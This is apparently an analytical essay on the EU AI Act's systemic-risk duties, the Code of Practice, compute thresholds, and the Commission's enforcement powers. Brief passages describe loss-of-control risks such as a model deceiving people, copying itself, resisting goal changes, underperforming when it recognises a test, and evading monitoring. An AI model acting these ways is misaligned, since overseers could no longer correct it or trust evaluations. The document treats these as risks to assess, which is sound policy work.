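The EU's duties for systemic-risk models began to apply on 2 August 2025, about five weeks before Korea published its draft decree. The AI Act states these duties in a few lines, and two documents from July 2025 supply most of the detail. The Commission's guidelines of 18 July explain which models and companies the rules cover. The Code of Practice of 10 July describes how a company can meet its duties. Thirteen independent experts drafted the Code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

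### Which models and companies the rules cover

The systemic-risk rules apply only to general-purpose models, which the Act defines without a measurable threshold. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a rule of thumb. A model is probably general-purpose if its developer used more than 10^23 FLOP to train it, a hundredth of the systemic-risk threshold, and it can generate text or speech, or turn a written description into images or video. The Commission based this figure on the compute developers had typically used to train models with about a billion parameters, because a recital in the Act treats models with at least that many parameters and a large amount of training data as general.

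Its examples show why it didn't simply count parameters. A model with 600 million parameters exceeds the 10^23 FLOP threshold, at 1.3 × 10^23, because it was trained on 36 trillion tokens. Another with 3.8 billion parameters falls short, at 7.5 × 10^22, because it was trained on only 3.3 trillion. The rule also has exceptions. A model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose even at 10^24 FLOP, while a model below 10^23 qualifies if it can do a wide range of tasks.

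For the 10^23 test, a developer counts only the operations that directly contribute to changing the model's parameters, but for the 10^25 test it counts nearly everything that makes the model more capable. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP for the main training run, 1 × 10^24 for fine-tuning and 1.5 × 10^24 to generate synthetic data that it keeps private. The total is 1.05 × 10^25, just over the threshold. Training a reward model, a separate model that scores the main model's answers during fine-tuning, would add nothing to the total. Neither would generating synthetic data that anyone can access, because the Commission thinks a developer may be unable to tell such data from other public text. On a literal reading, the developer in this example could reduce its total to 9 × 10^24 by publishing the synthetic data.

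A provider should estimate the total training compute before the main training run starts. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the provider has two weeks from then to notify the Commission, and the notification must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain the method. If the estimate is lower, the provider must keep track of the total, even after release, because the Commission treats the provider's later work on a model as part of the same model's lifecycle. For example, a model released at 9 × 10^24 FLOP would cross the threshold if its provider used another 2 × 10^24 FLOP on an update.

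To rebut the presumption that its model is among the most advanced, a provider should submit benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training has not finished. The guidelines also strongly advise providers to describe anything else that affects the model's abilities, such as its architecture, training data, training techniques and expected use of tools. The arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question, and the Commission will consider how far the model exceeds the threshold. A provider whose model performs poorly therefore has a better chance if the model was trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP than with 2 × 10^26.

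The Commission will not consider safeguards when deciding whether a model poses a systemic risk. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon poses such a risk even if its developer has trained it to refuse those requests. The refusals count later, as part of the developer's work to reduce the risk. This is sensible, because safeguards can fail, and a company that was exempt from the rules because of its safeguards would no longer have to keep testing them.

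### The one-third rule

A company that modifies somebody else's model may become a provider itself. The AI Act doesn't specify how large a change this takes, but under the guidelines the company becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the original was a systemic-risk model, the Commission presumes that the modified version is one too, and the company must notify the Commission and take on the extra duties.

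Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, a third of which is about 1.27 × 10^25. A company would have to train the model on another 5.2 trillion tokens to use that much, which would take 10,000 H100 chips about a month. A hospital group that fine-tuned the model on 10 billion tokens of medical notes would use about 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly a five-hundredth of the threshold. The Commission concedes that few modifications currently reach the threshold and calls the rule "primarily forward-looking".

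If a company cannot find out or estimate how much compute went into the original model, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model. For a model the size of Llama, this is about a quarter of the figure that would apply if the company knew the original compute, so a company that lacks this information faces a stricter test.

The one-third rule measures the size of a modification, but a small modification can be more dangerous than a large one. Fine-tuning that uses little compute can remove a model's refusals. The Commission reasons that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee the effects of very large modifications, which implies that the provider should plan for smaller ones. The Korean guidelines avoid this problem because their test is whether fine-tuning changes the system's scope or risks, but that is harder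 for a company to check.

The guidelines do not bind companies, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them, so a provider that counts its compute differently should be ready to defend its method.

### The four duties in Article 55

Article 55 gives the provider of a systemic-risk model four duties, which the European Commission summarizes in its FAQ:

- evaluate the model with standardized protocols and state-of-the-art tools, and carry out adversarial testing;
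- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from the model's development, its release or its use;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them, with possible remedies, to the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities; and
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and other attacks.

These duties are in addition to those for all general-purpose models, such as documenting the model and publishing a summary of its training data. Open-source developers are exempt from some of the general duties unless their model has systemic risk. Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

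Article 55 does not name particular risks, choose tests or set a level of risk that is too high for release. The Code of Practice names the risks and sets a fixed procedure within which companies largely choose the tests and decide what level of risk is too high.

### The four named risks

The Code has three chapters. Those on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models, while the chapter on safety and security is only for providers of systemic-risk models. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces its text, which requires every signatory to assess four risks:

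- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.** The model makes attacks or accidents with such weapons or materials much easier or more destructive.
- **Loss of control.** People can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model, for example because it deceives them, copies itself or resists changes to its goals.
- **Cyber offence.** The model enables sophisticated cyberattacks on a large scale, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
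- **Harmful manipulation.** The model helps someone distort the beliefs or behavior of large populations, or of people who make important decisions, through persuasion, deception or personal targeting.

A signatory must also search for other systemic risks. It starts from the areas of harm in the Act's definition, for which the Code gives examples, including discrimination, loss of privacy, environmental damage, threats to economic security and the concentration of power. The signatory consults past incidents and what it knows about similar models. It then considers where each risk might come from, such as the model's abilities, a tendency toward bias, or its number of users. Finally, it decides which risks meet the rest of the Act's definition, including the requirement that a risk be specific to high-impact capabilities.

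A provider could decide that discrimination in hiring is not a systemic risk, although the Code lists discrimination as an example. It might know that its model is biased and that thousands of employers use it, but still conclude that older and smaller models are just as biased, so the risk is not specific to advanced capabilities. It could then stop assessing the risk. It cannot exclude cyber offence or the other named risks in this way.

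### Cyber offence, from scenario to report

The Future of Life Institute's text requires a full risk assessment at least before a company puts a model on the market. The company must first write a framework that explains how it will manage systemic risks, and finish it within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before the release. The following example uses an invented company, but the steps come from the Code.

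The company first describes how its model might lead to a large cyberattack. In one scenario, a criminal gang with ordinary programming skills asks the model to look for unknown flaws in a program that many hospitals use. The model finds one and writes code to exploit it, and the gang shuts down 200 hospitals at once. The company would probably need other scenarios too, since a team of professional hackers would use the model differently.

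The company next evaluates its model by studying past attacks and the abilities of rival models, and then running tests. Testers might give the model programs with unpublished flaws and count how many it can find and exploit. They must be at least as skilled at getting results from the model as the attackers in the scenario, and they need access to a version with as few safeguards as possible. They must also reduce the chance that the model recognizes the test and underperforms. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 working days for most evaluations. Qualified outsiders must also test the model, unless the company searched for them early and found none, or the model is no riskier than one the company has already assessed.

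The company uses the scenarios and test results to estimate how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. The Code allows it to express the estimate as a verbal rating such as "moderate", a position on a grid, or a range of probabilities combined with a range of damage in euros. This gives companies a lot of freedom, but requiring exact figures would be worse because they would be falsely precise, as nobody has good statistics on attacks that have not yet happened.

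The company must then decide whether the risk is acceptable. For each named risk, its framework has to define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. For cyber offence, the tiers might be:

1. The model helps trained attackers work faster.
2. The model lets amateurs exploit unknown flaws in ordinary software.
3. The model can attack a well-defended network without human help.

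Suppose the tests place the model in tier 2, and the framework allows release at that tier only with strong safeguards. The company must also leave a safety margin in case the testers underestimated the model's ability or attackers get around the safeguards. If it judges the risk unacceptable, it may not go ahead until it has reduced the risk.

The company might train the model to refuse requests for attack code, filter what users ask and what the model answers, and at first give access only to vetted security firms. It must also protect the parameters, because someone who stole them could remove all these safeguards. At a minimum, this protection must withstand disloyal staff and a group comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and a budget of up to €1 million. Foreign governments can spend far more, and the Code covers them only as "other expected threat actors".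 After adding its safeguards, the company repeats the assessment. CSET describes the procedure as a cycle that the provider repeats until every identified risk is acceptable.

As the last step before release, the company normally sends the AI Office a Model Report explaining why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what would undermine that judgment. In this example, giving the model new hacking tools might undermine it. The report includes the test results and at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. The company must update the report at least every six months for its most capable models, unless the model has not changed or another exception applies. If an attack carried out with the model's help seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, the company must send a first incident report within two days of learning of the model's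 role. The deadline for other serious cybersecurity breaches is five days.

A provider can skip the outside evaluators if its model scores no higher than a suitable reference model on tests of general ability and cyber skills, and nothing else suggests that it is more dangerous. The reference can be a model that was on the market before the Code appeared, even though its provider never assessed it under the Code. This exemption saves work on minor releases, but it depends on the assumption that the models of early 2025 were safe enough unless someone has reason to think otherwise.

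The Code's procedure is far more specific than Article 55, but it leaves the most important judgment, how much risk is acceptable, to each company. It does not specify how much risk of a hospital attack is too much, so two companies could get identical test results and make opposite decisions. But both would have to justify their decisions to the AI Office in reports that are normally unredacted. Signatories also commit to holding back any model whose risks they find unacceptable, which Korea's Article 32 does not require.

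### Who is responsible inside a company

Because companies judge their own risks, it matters who inside them makes the judgment. Commitment 8 of the Code covers this. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published in October 2026, explains how to interpret the commitment. It concentrates on Measure 8.1, where it finds the greatest need for clarification. According to the report, the measure requires a provider to assign four responsibilities. The last column gives the Code's suggestions for who should hold them.

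| Responsibility | Task | Possible holder |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervise how the company manages systemic risk | A risk committee of the board |
| Ownership | Manage the risks and respond to serious incidents | Head of research or product |
| Support and monitoring | Help with risk management and check it | Chief risk officer |
| Assurance | Advise the board on whether the process is adequate | Head of internal audit |

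The Code presumes that a company with this arrangement meets Measure 8.1, though other arrangements may also comply. One condition is that the chief risk officer does not also run research or product development. In the cyber example, the head of research may be eager to release the model. A risk officer who isn't responsible for launching it would check the estimate, and an auditor would tell the board whether both had followed the framework.

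The report interprets Commitment 8 by its wording, context and purpose, as EU lawyers usually do. It also applies proportionality, which allows simpler arrangements in small firms, and *effet utile*, the principle that a rule should have a practical effect. Appointing a risk officer would hardly satisfy the second principle if the officer had no staff and could not see the test results. Measure 8.2 supports this reading because it requires companies to give enough staff, money, information and computing power to the people responsible. Measure 8.3 adds a duty to promote a "healthy risk culture", for example by letting staff challenge decisions. The report compares all three measures with good practice in other safety-critical industries and sets priorities for carrying them out, with a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1.

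### Who signed and who refused

Signing the Code is voluntary, but Article 55 binds companies either way. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that following the Code is an adequate way to show compliance. A company that doesn't sign must explain how its own measures satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the Code's, and can expect more questions from the AI Office.

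Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the Code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Euronews (Kroet, 2025). The second complaint has some merit, since Article 55 does not mention risk committees or six-monthly reports. But a code that only repeated the article would have been useless as guidance, and Meta can still propose other ways to comply.

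Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It said it supported AI safety but considered other parts of the Code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions an overreach (quoted in The Star, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, 2025). It therefore has to show compliance with the transparency and copyright rules by other means.

In a second article, Kroet (2025) reported 26 first signatories on 1 August, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM. A later list from the European Commission had 28 names, not counting xAI, and the current one, on the Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, has 21. The eight firms no longer listed were small, so their absence matters little for systemic risk. Meta and DeepSeek are not on the current list, but OpenAI and Anthropic still are. So are Mistral and Aleph Alpha, whose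 fears of regulation had nearly blocked the rules in 2023.

### The dispute over the list

The drafters cut a longer list down to four named risks. Their first draft, in late 2024, named six, and the second separated the main systemic risks from "additional" ones that companies could consider. Tech Policy Press' *Human rights are universal, not optional* reports that the third draft, in March 2025, required companies to assess only these four and made assessing discrimination optional.

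Many critics thought the drafters had put speculative dangers ahead of harms that were already happening. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, wrote that the first draft favored "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood" over present risks to fundamental rights (CDT 2024). Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* comments warned that if companies put most of their effort into the named risks, they would have less left for risks with better evidence. Hugging Face also doubted that testing a model without regard to how people use it could properly address those other risks.

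The third draft brought sharper protests. 5Rights Foundation's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter, objected that the draft made measures against child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images voluntary. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act also wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. Their *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025) insisted that risks to fundamental rights and democracy were systemic risks that the leading providers had to assess, and that making this voluntary "was never the intention". Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* counts seven signatories, who had all led work on the Act for Parliament or for their political groups. Their view is good evidence of what Parliament wanted, though a court would give more weight to the words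 of the Act.

ALLAI's *Draft GPAI Code of Practice Feedback* (2024) proposed adding economic risks: the displacement of workers, large-scale unfair competition, dependence on a few similar models, and AI providers that become "too big to fail". Several of these are closer to the financial meaning of systemic risk than any of the four named risks, because the danger comes from how much everyone else depends on a few companies.

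The drafters' reply relies on the word "specific" in the Act's definition, which the chairs of the group that wrote the safety chapter called the core of the definition in a statement published with the final Code. They had written the chapter assuming it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, and they wanted the Commission to confirm that the duties covered only risks specific to the frontier.

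CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) argues that this reading is too narrow. It points out that Recital 110 of the Act mentions harmful bias and loss of privacy, and that the International AI Safety Report of 2025 treats privacy and environmental risks as systemic. The recital shows that such risks can be systemic, but it cannot override the definition's requirement that a risk be "specific".

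The drafters' argument works better for some risks than for others. It works well for market concentration, which comes mainly from the cost of building models and from customers' dependence on them. Competition law may also be better able to address that risk. The argument is weaker for privacy, because an advanced model may be much better than an older one at working out someone's health or politics from scattered posts. It fails for the displacement of workers, since better models can do more of people's jobs. A different reason to leave displacement off the list is that developers can hardly train a model to refuse useful work, though they can train it to refuse to write attack code.

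The final Code partly meets the critics' objections. Signatories now commit to searching for other systemic risks, and they must consider rights, privacy, child sexual abuse material and the concentration of power when they do. The Code still treats the four named risks more strictly, because companies cannot rule them out at the start and must set measurable tiers for them. A company that decides discrimination is not a systemic risk of its model must describe in its Model Report how it searched for such risks, which gives the AI Office a basis for questioning the decision.

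## 2024 to 2026: does training compute still identify the riskiest models?

In July 2024, weeks before the AI Act entered into force, Hooker (2024) concluded in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that compute thresholds were "likely to fail to mitigate risk". Part of her evidence came from a public leaderboard for open models, where the best models with fewer than 13 billion parameters overtook more and more of the larger ones within two years. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B beat BLOOM, which has 176 billion.

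These comparisons use parameter counts, but the legal thresholds are set in operations. By the formula in the first section, training Falcon on 3.5 trillion tokens took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and training Llama-3 8B on 15 trillion tokens took about 7.2 × 10^23. Falcon is 22 times as large but used only about five times as much compute. BLOOM is also far larger than Llama-3 8B, but it was trained on only about 366 billion tokens and used less compute, about 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP. A compute threshold therefore accounts for the part of the small models' success that came from longer training, but not for the rest, which came from better methods.

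Hooker also argued that researchers are bad at predicting which abilities appear at which scale, so nobody can say whether a threshold is in the right place. Neither the American order nor the AI Act explained its figure. Some risks that grow with model size, such as toxic output and leaks of memorized personal data, were already present in models far below 10^25 FLOP. She also complained that lawmakers had not specified what to count, which invited companies to manipulate the total. The Commission's 2025 guidelines addressed much of that complaint. Her doubts about the link between compute and ability have become harder to answer, because developers now have several ways to build a more capable model without a larger training run.

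### Better algorithms and data

A developer can build a more capable model with the same training compute by removing duplicates and poor material from the training text or by improving the model's design. These gains are hard to measure over several years because models soon reach the top scores on most benchmarks and researchers replace the tests. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) placed models and benchmarks on a single scale of ability and difficulty, so that they could compare models that had not taken the same tests. They estimated that the compute needed to match an older model falls about sixfold each year.

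Take a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today. At that rate:

- after one year, it needs 10^26 ÷ 6 ≈ 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP;
- after log 10 ÷ log 6 ≈ 1.29 years, or about 15 months, it needs 10^25 FLOP; and
- after two years, it needs about 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

A capability that at first requires a model at the Korean threshold would thus be available below the EU threshold 15 months later. If efficiency improved only threefold a year, this would take about 25 months.

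The same problem affects the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. At a sixfold gain each year, training would have become about 65 times more efficient between August 2024, when the Act entered into force, and December 2026. Matching a model that took 10^25 FLOP to train in August 2024 would now take about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, which is close to the figure the Commission uses to decide whether a model is general-purpose.

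That last result is less certain than the 15 months, because many improvements work better in larger training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers, in which a mixture of experts might make training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP and four times as efficient at 10^25. A developer who shrinks a training run therefore loses some of the efficiency gain. The loss is probably modest when the run shrinks by a factor of ten but could be considerable when it shrinks by a factor of 65.

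Leading developers mostly use better methods to build stronger models rather than to reduce training compute, so their models can stay above a fixed compute threshold while other companies match last year's leading models using too little compute to reach it. Whether this is a failure depends on the threshold's purpose. The AI Act compares a model with the most advanced models of the day, so abilities that qualified last year can stop qualifying. But a model that can help an amateur build a biological weapon does not become harmless because a better model exists. Defenses may improve, though there is no reason to expect this within 15 months.

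### More compute for each answer

In September 2024, OpenAI previewed o1, a model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Such "reasoning models" use more compute for each answer. Users can also use more compute by asking the same question many times and keeping the best result. If a model finds a working attack on a program in 5% of its attempts, the chance that at least one of 50 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. An attacker can easily tell which attempts succeeded by testing them.

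These attempts use almost no compute compared with training. Generating a token takes only a forward pass, or about two operations per active parameter. For a model with 37 billion active parameters that writes 20,000 tokens per attempt, 50 attempts take about 7.4 × 10^16 FLOP. A single H100 chip running at a tenth of its peak speed would finish in about 12 minutes. Neither the EU's total nor Korea's includes this compute, because it is used after training.

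The UK AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* reports that evaluators usually limit how much compute an AI agent may use on a task. Raising the limit changes how capable agents appear, how difficult a task they can solve, and how fast the leading models seem to be improving. The institute had already found in March 2026 that tests with modest limits understated what models could do in cyberattacks.

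*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that extra compute while a model is in use could make a model below a threshold as powerful as those above it. But models reach plateaus where more compute stops helping, and a GPT-4-level model probably could not make good use of 100,000 times its usual amount. This compute is also hard to include in a legal threshold, because the total would depend on how each customer used the model. The same model could be above the threshold at a bank and below it at a school.

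Reasoning at length helps strong models as well as weak ones, so it need not change which model is the most dangerous. But 10^25 FLOP of training now allows more harm than it did when lawmakers chose that figure. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index of model capabilities has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. Epoch AI notes that this roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and of reinforcement learning, in which a developer trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. The timing suggests but does not prove that these developments caused the faster growth.

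### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model on the output of a large "teacher" model. The student learns from the teacher's finished solutions instead of discovering them through compute-intensive trial and error. The law firm Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* points out that the student may be nearly as capable as its teacher and still take less than 10^25 FLOP to train.

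The EU's counting rules make this easier, because they leave out the compute used to train the teacher. A student trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP stays well below the EU threshold even if its teacher took 10^26 FLOP. Fenwick replies that this strategy may not work, because the EU can also classify a model by its capabilities. But few developers would volunteer for that, and the Commission would first have to notice the model.

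### DeepSeek's R1

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open reasoning model. DeepSeek started with its V3 model, whose efficient training had taken about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and used reinforcement learning to teach it to reason at length. DeepSeek later reported that this second stage took about 147,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, which is as fast as the H100 for this purpose. Running at full speed, the chips would have performed about 5.2 × 10^23 FLOP in that time, so R1's total was below 4 × 10^24 FLOP. That is less than 40% of the EU threshold and less than 4% of Korea's.

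V3 had solved 39% of the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students. R1 solved 80%, about the same as o1. In *The State of AI Report 2026*, Benaich (2026) counts R1 as the first model to fulfill his prediction that an open model would surpass o1. It would be more accurate to say that R1 matched o1, since o1 remained ahead on some other tests, including one of graduate-level science questions.

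DeepSeek then used about 800,000 training samples, most of them generated with R1, to fine-tune smaller models from other companies. One was Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, which has 32 billion parameters, and the fine-tuned version solved 73% of the AIME problems. Alibaba had trained the original on about 18 trillion tokens, using about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. If DeepSeek's samples averaged 10,000 tokens, one pass through them would have added about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a two-thousandth of the original training compute. Under the EU's one-third rule, a change this small does not make a company the provider of the modified model.

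R1 showed how quickly a follower could catch up while remaining below both thresholds. It did not prove that a developer can lead the field with a small training run, because OpenAI had shown a few months earlier that the approach worked. Skill at competition mathematics is also different from the ability to help with weapons or cyberattacks. Because DeepSeek published the model's parameters, anyone could fine-tune it to remove its safeguards.

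### Anthropic's disclosure

R1 trailed the leading models, so defenders of thresholds could still argue that the leaders needed the largest training runs. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was the standard, argued that frontier language models "have consistently been those trained with the most compute". On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, which makes this argument hard to maintain. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who co-led the 2020 study of scaling laws, attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, though he still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

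The figure covers reinforcement learning as well as the main training run, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong forum discussion. It applies to most models, but Vladimir Nesov, who takes part in the discussion, thinks Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, probably used more compute.

A threshold of 10^26 FLOP therefore misses some of the world's most capable models, and Korean law exempts those models however dangerous they may be. The EU threshold is less affected, because a model below 10^26 can still be well above 10^25. 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that McCandlish said a threshold of 10^25 would bring more Claude models under regulation, so some of the models that a 10^26 threshold misses must lie between the two figures. But if a model took 6 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026, a competitor improving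 at the rate Ho and colleagues estimated could match it with 10^25 a year later.

McCandlish added that the rules had already failed to cover an incident involving the company Hugging Face because they relied on the 10^26 threshold. Anthropic had supported that threshold in California's SB 53 as a starting point, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. This expected effect on Anthropic makes its recommendation more credible, although a lower threshold would also burden smaller competitors.

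A second piece of evidence in Kaplan's post concerns how loss relates to capabilities. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had nearly the same loss after their main training run but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137, against 149 for o3. Comparisons between the two companies are rough, because the companies measure loss on different texts and the index combines results from different test setups. But the three Claude models come from one company, and something other than the main training run must explain most of the difference in their scores. In 2024, Heim and Koessler had expected that run to remain decisive.

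### Estimating and counting the models

Anthropic also stated that public estimates of its training compute had typically been too high. If a developer publishes its model's parameter and token counts, as Meta did for Llama 3, anyone can use the formula to get a close estimate. If it reveals only how many chips it used and for how long, outsiders have to guess how efficiently the chips ran. Leading companies now usually reveal neither, so outsiders estimate compute from clues such as the price of using a model, its likely profit margin and the hardware available at the time.

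Nesov's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 series shows how inaccurate such reasoning can be. He first guessed 3 × 10^26 FLOP, assuming that Anthropic trained the models with the equivalent of 50,000 H100 chips and stored numbers in an 8-bit format. After the disclosure, he thought 25,000 chips and a 16-bit format more likely. An H100 performs half as many 16-bit operations per second as 8-bit ones, so the two changes reduce the estimate to a quarter, or about 7.5 × 10^25. This lowers it from three times Korea's threshold to below the threshold.

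The legal measure also has a weakness, because the AI Act's definition counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one. If two companies used the same chips for the same number of days, the one that chose the 8-bit format could report twice as much compute.

The Commission allows providers a 30% margin, and an outside estimate that is wrong by a factor of four is far too imprecise to settle whether a model is covered. A regulator can still use it to decide which company to question. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* also raises the possibility that developers will learn to spread a training run over many sites. This would not change the number of operations, but it would make a large run harder to spot from its buildings and power supply.

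With these caveats, the number of models above the EU threshold has clearly grown. Heim and Koessler could name four in July 2024. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30, from 12 developers. Far fewer had passed 10^26. Epoch AI estimates that the first to do so was xAI's Grok 3, from February 2025. If that estimate is right, the Korean compute condition covers Grok 3 but not several much more capable Claude models released more than a year later.

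*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) gives a median projection of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028, with the number rising faster each year. It is too early to judge the forecast, but the second figure looks doubtful after Anthropic's disclosure. Kumar and Manning extrapolated from past training runs, whose sizes were mostly outsiders' estimates, and they wrote before it was clear that a developer could stay at the frontier with less than 10^26. The first figure matters more for the EU. The drafters of the Code's safety chapter expected it to apply to between 5 and 15 companies, and Kumar and Manning warn that so many models could strain regulators and burden developers who pose little risk. The EU threshold may therefore cover more and more unremarkable models but miss efficient, dangerous ones.

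### Moving the threshold or adding to it

Defenders of compute thresholds can answer, as Heim and Koessler did, that compute is only a first filter. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) and *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) present the same view. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) adds that until governments can evaluate models well themselves, compute and cost "may be the only tenable proxy available".

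This is a good answer to the complaint that a threshold covers harmless models, but it does not help with dangerous models below the threshold. In 2024, defenders of the threshold could assume that such models were rare. Among the leading developers' models, dangerous ones below 10^25 FLOP may still be rare, but dangerous ones below 10^26 no longer are.

The obvious remedy is to lower the higher figure, as Anthropic proposes. In October 2026, David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objected to a draft US bill with a threshold of 10^25. He said that it would eventually cover much smaller start-ups, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He has a point that smaller companies would reach the threshold as computing prices fall. Heim and Koessler put the cost of 10^25 operations at about $7 million in 2024,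 and at the rate of price decline they assumed, it would be about half that by late 2026.

Lowering the figure once would not be enough, either. To keep covering the same capability, lawmakers would have to divide the threshold by ten every 15 months. A threshold of 10^25 in December 2026 would have to fall to 10^24 by March 2028. A training run of that size should then cost only a few hundred thousand dollars, which many university groups could afford. A compute threshold therefore cannot follow a fixed level of danger for long without covering small developers.

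Hooker suggested a threshold that adjusts each year to cover a set share of the newest models, ranked by compute and several measures of performance. Kumar and Manning tested a simpler version, which covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. It would add a steady 14 to 16 models a year. This would keep the regulator's workload manageable, but a company could not tell in advance whether it was covered, because that would depend on the size of its competitors' training runs, which they keep secret. One huge, badly designed training run could also raise the threshold above better models trained with less compute.

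Heim and Koessler considered "effective compute" highly promising. This measure multiplies the number of operations by the efficiency of the developer's methods, so a company that trains six times as efficiently as the standard would report six times as much compute for the same number of operations. It would correct the main fault in the present figure, but someone would have to measure each company's efficiency, and the methods behind it are among the industry's most valuable secrets.

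A regulator could also look at the loss itself. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on loss and not cross them until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea but objected that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. A limit on loss alone could push developers to do more reinforcement learning, which has its own risks. Anthropic would rather combine tests of the finished model's capabilities, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI contributes to building the next model. It would also have outside evaluators inside the companies.

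Such tests come closest to measuring what the law is meant to address. They are much better than they were in 2023, although AISI's results show that a model's score still depends on how much compute the testers allow. The larger difficulty is that someone must first decide whose models to test. Recommendations announced in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) would require independent testing during training, development and release, which is possible only if the state knows who is training which models. Heim and Koessler call it misguided to argue over whether capability thresholds are better than compute thresholds, since regulators can use one to supplement the other.

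A developer's size is easier to establish than either. California's SB 53 imposes its heaviest duties only on developers that pass the compute threshold and have large revenues. According to a California State Assembly analysis, lawmakers raised the revenue figure from $100 million to $500 million in response to opposition. The revenue requirement protects start-ups from the problem Sacks describes, but a rich laboratory that sells little could escape those duties. User numbers, which the EU can already consider, still have the drawbacks Google pointed out in 2023.

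California's revenue test and Korea's conditions on technology and risk apply in addition to the compute threshold, so they can only exclude models that meet it. The EU can also designate models that fall below its threshold, and this power is the only one of these mechanisms that could cover a model like R1.

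## 2026: EU enforcement begins while Korea's detailed rules remain under review

During the first year of the EU's systemic-risk duties, the Commission could ask providers questions but could not compel them to answer. It gained that power on 2 August 2026. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that Henna Virkkunen had told a member of the European Parliament that requests for information and, where necessary, access to models would "become mandatory" on that date. Korea's Act was in force by that summer, but MSIT was still consulting on the notice setting out how companies should carry out Article 32.

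### What the Commission gained in August

The Commission has four powers over providers of general-purpose models, which it exercises through the AI Office. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* presents the first three as steps of increasing severity.

- Article 91 lets it demand documents and information. A request must state its legal basis, its purpose, what the provider has to supply and by when, as the European Commission's *Article 91* sets out. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider first.
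- Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself, if the documents do not settle whether the provider complies or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. Independent experts can do this work on its behalf, according to a recital reproduced by SpringLex (2024).
- Article 93 lets it require a provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
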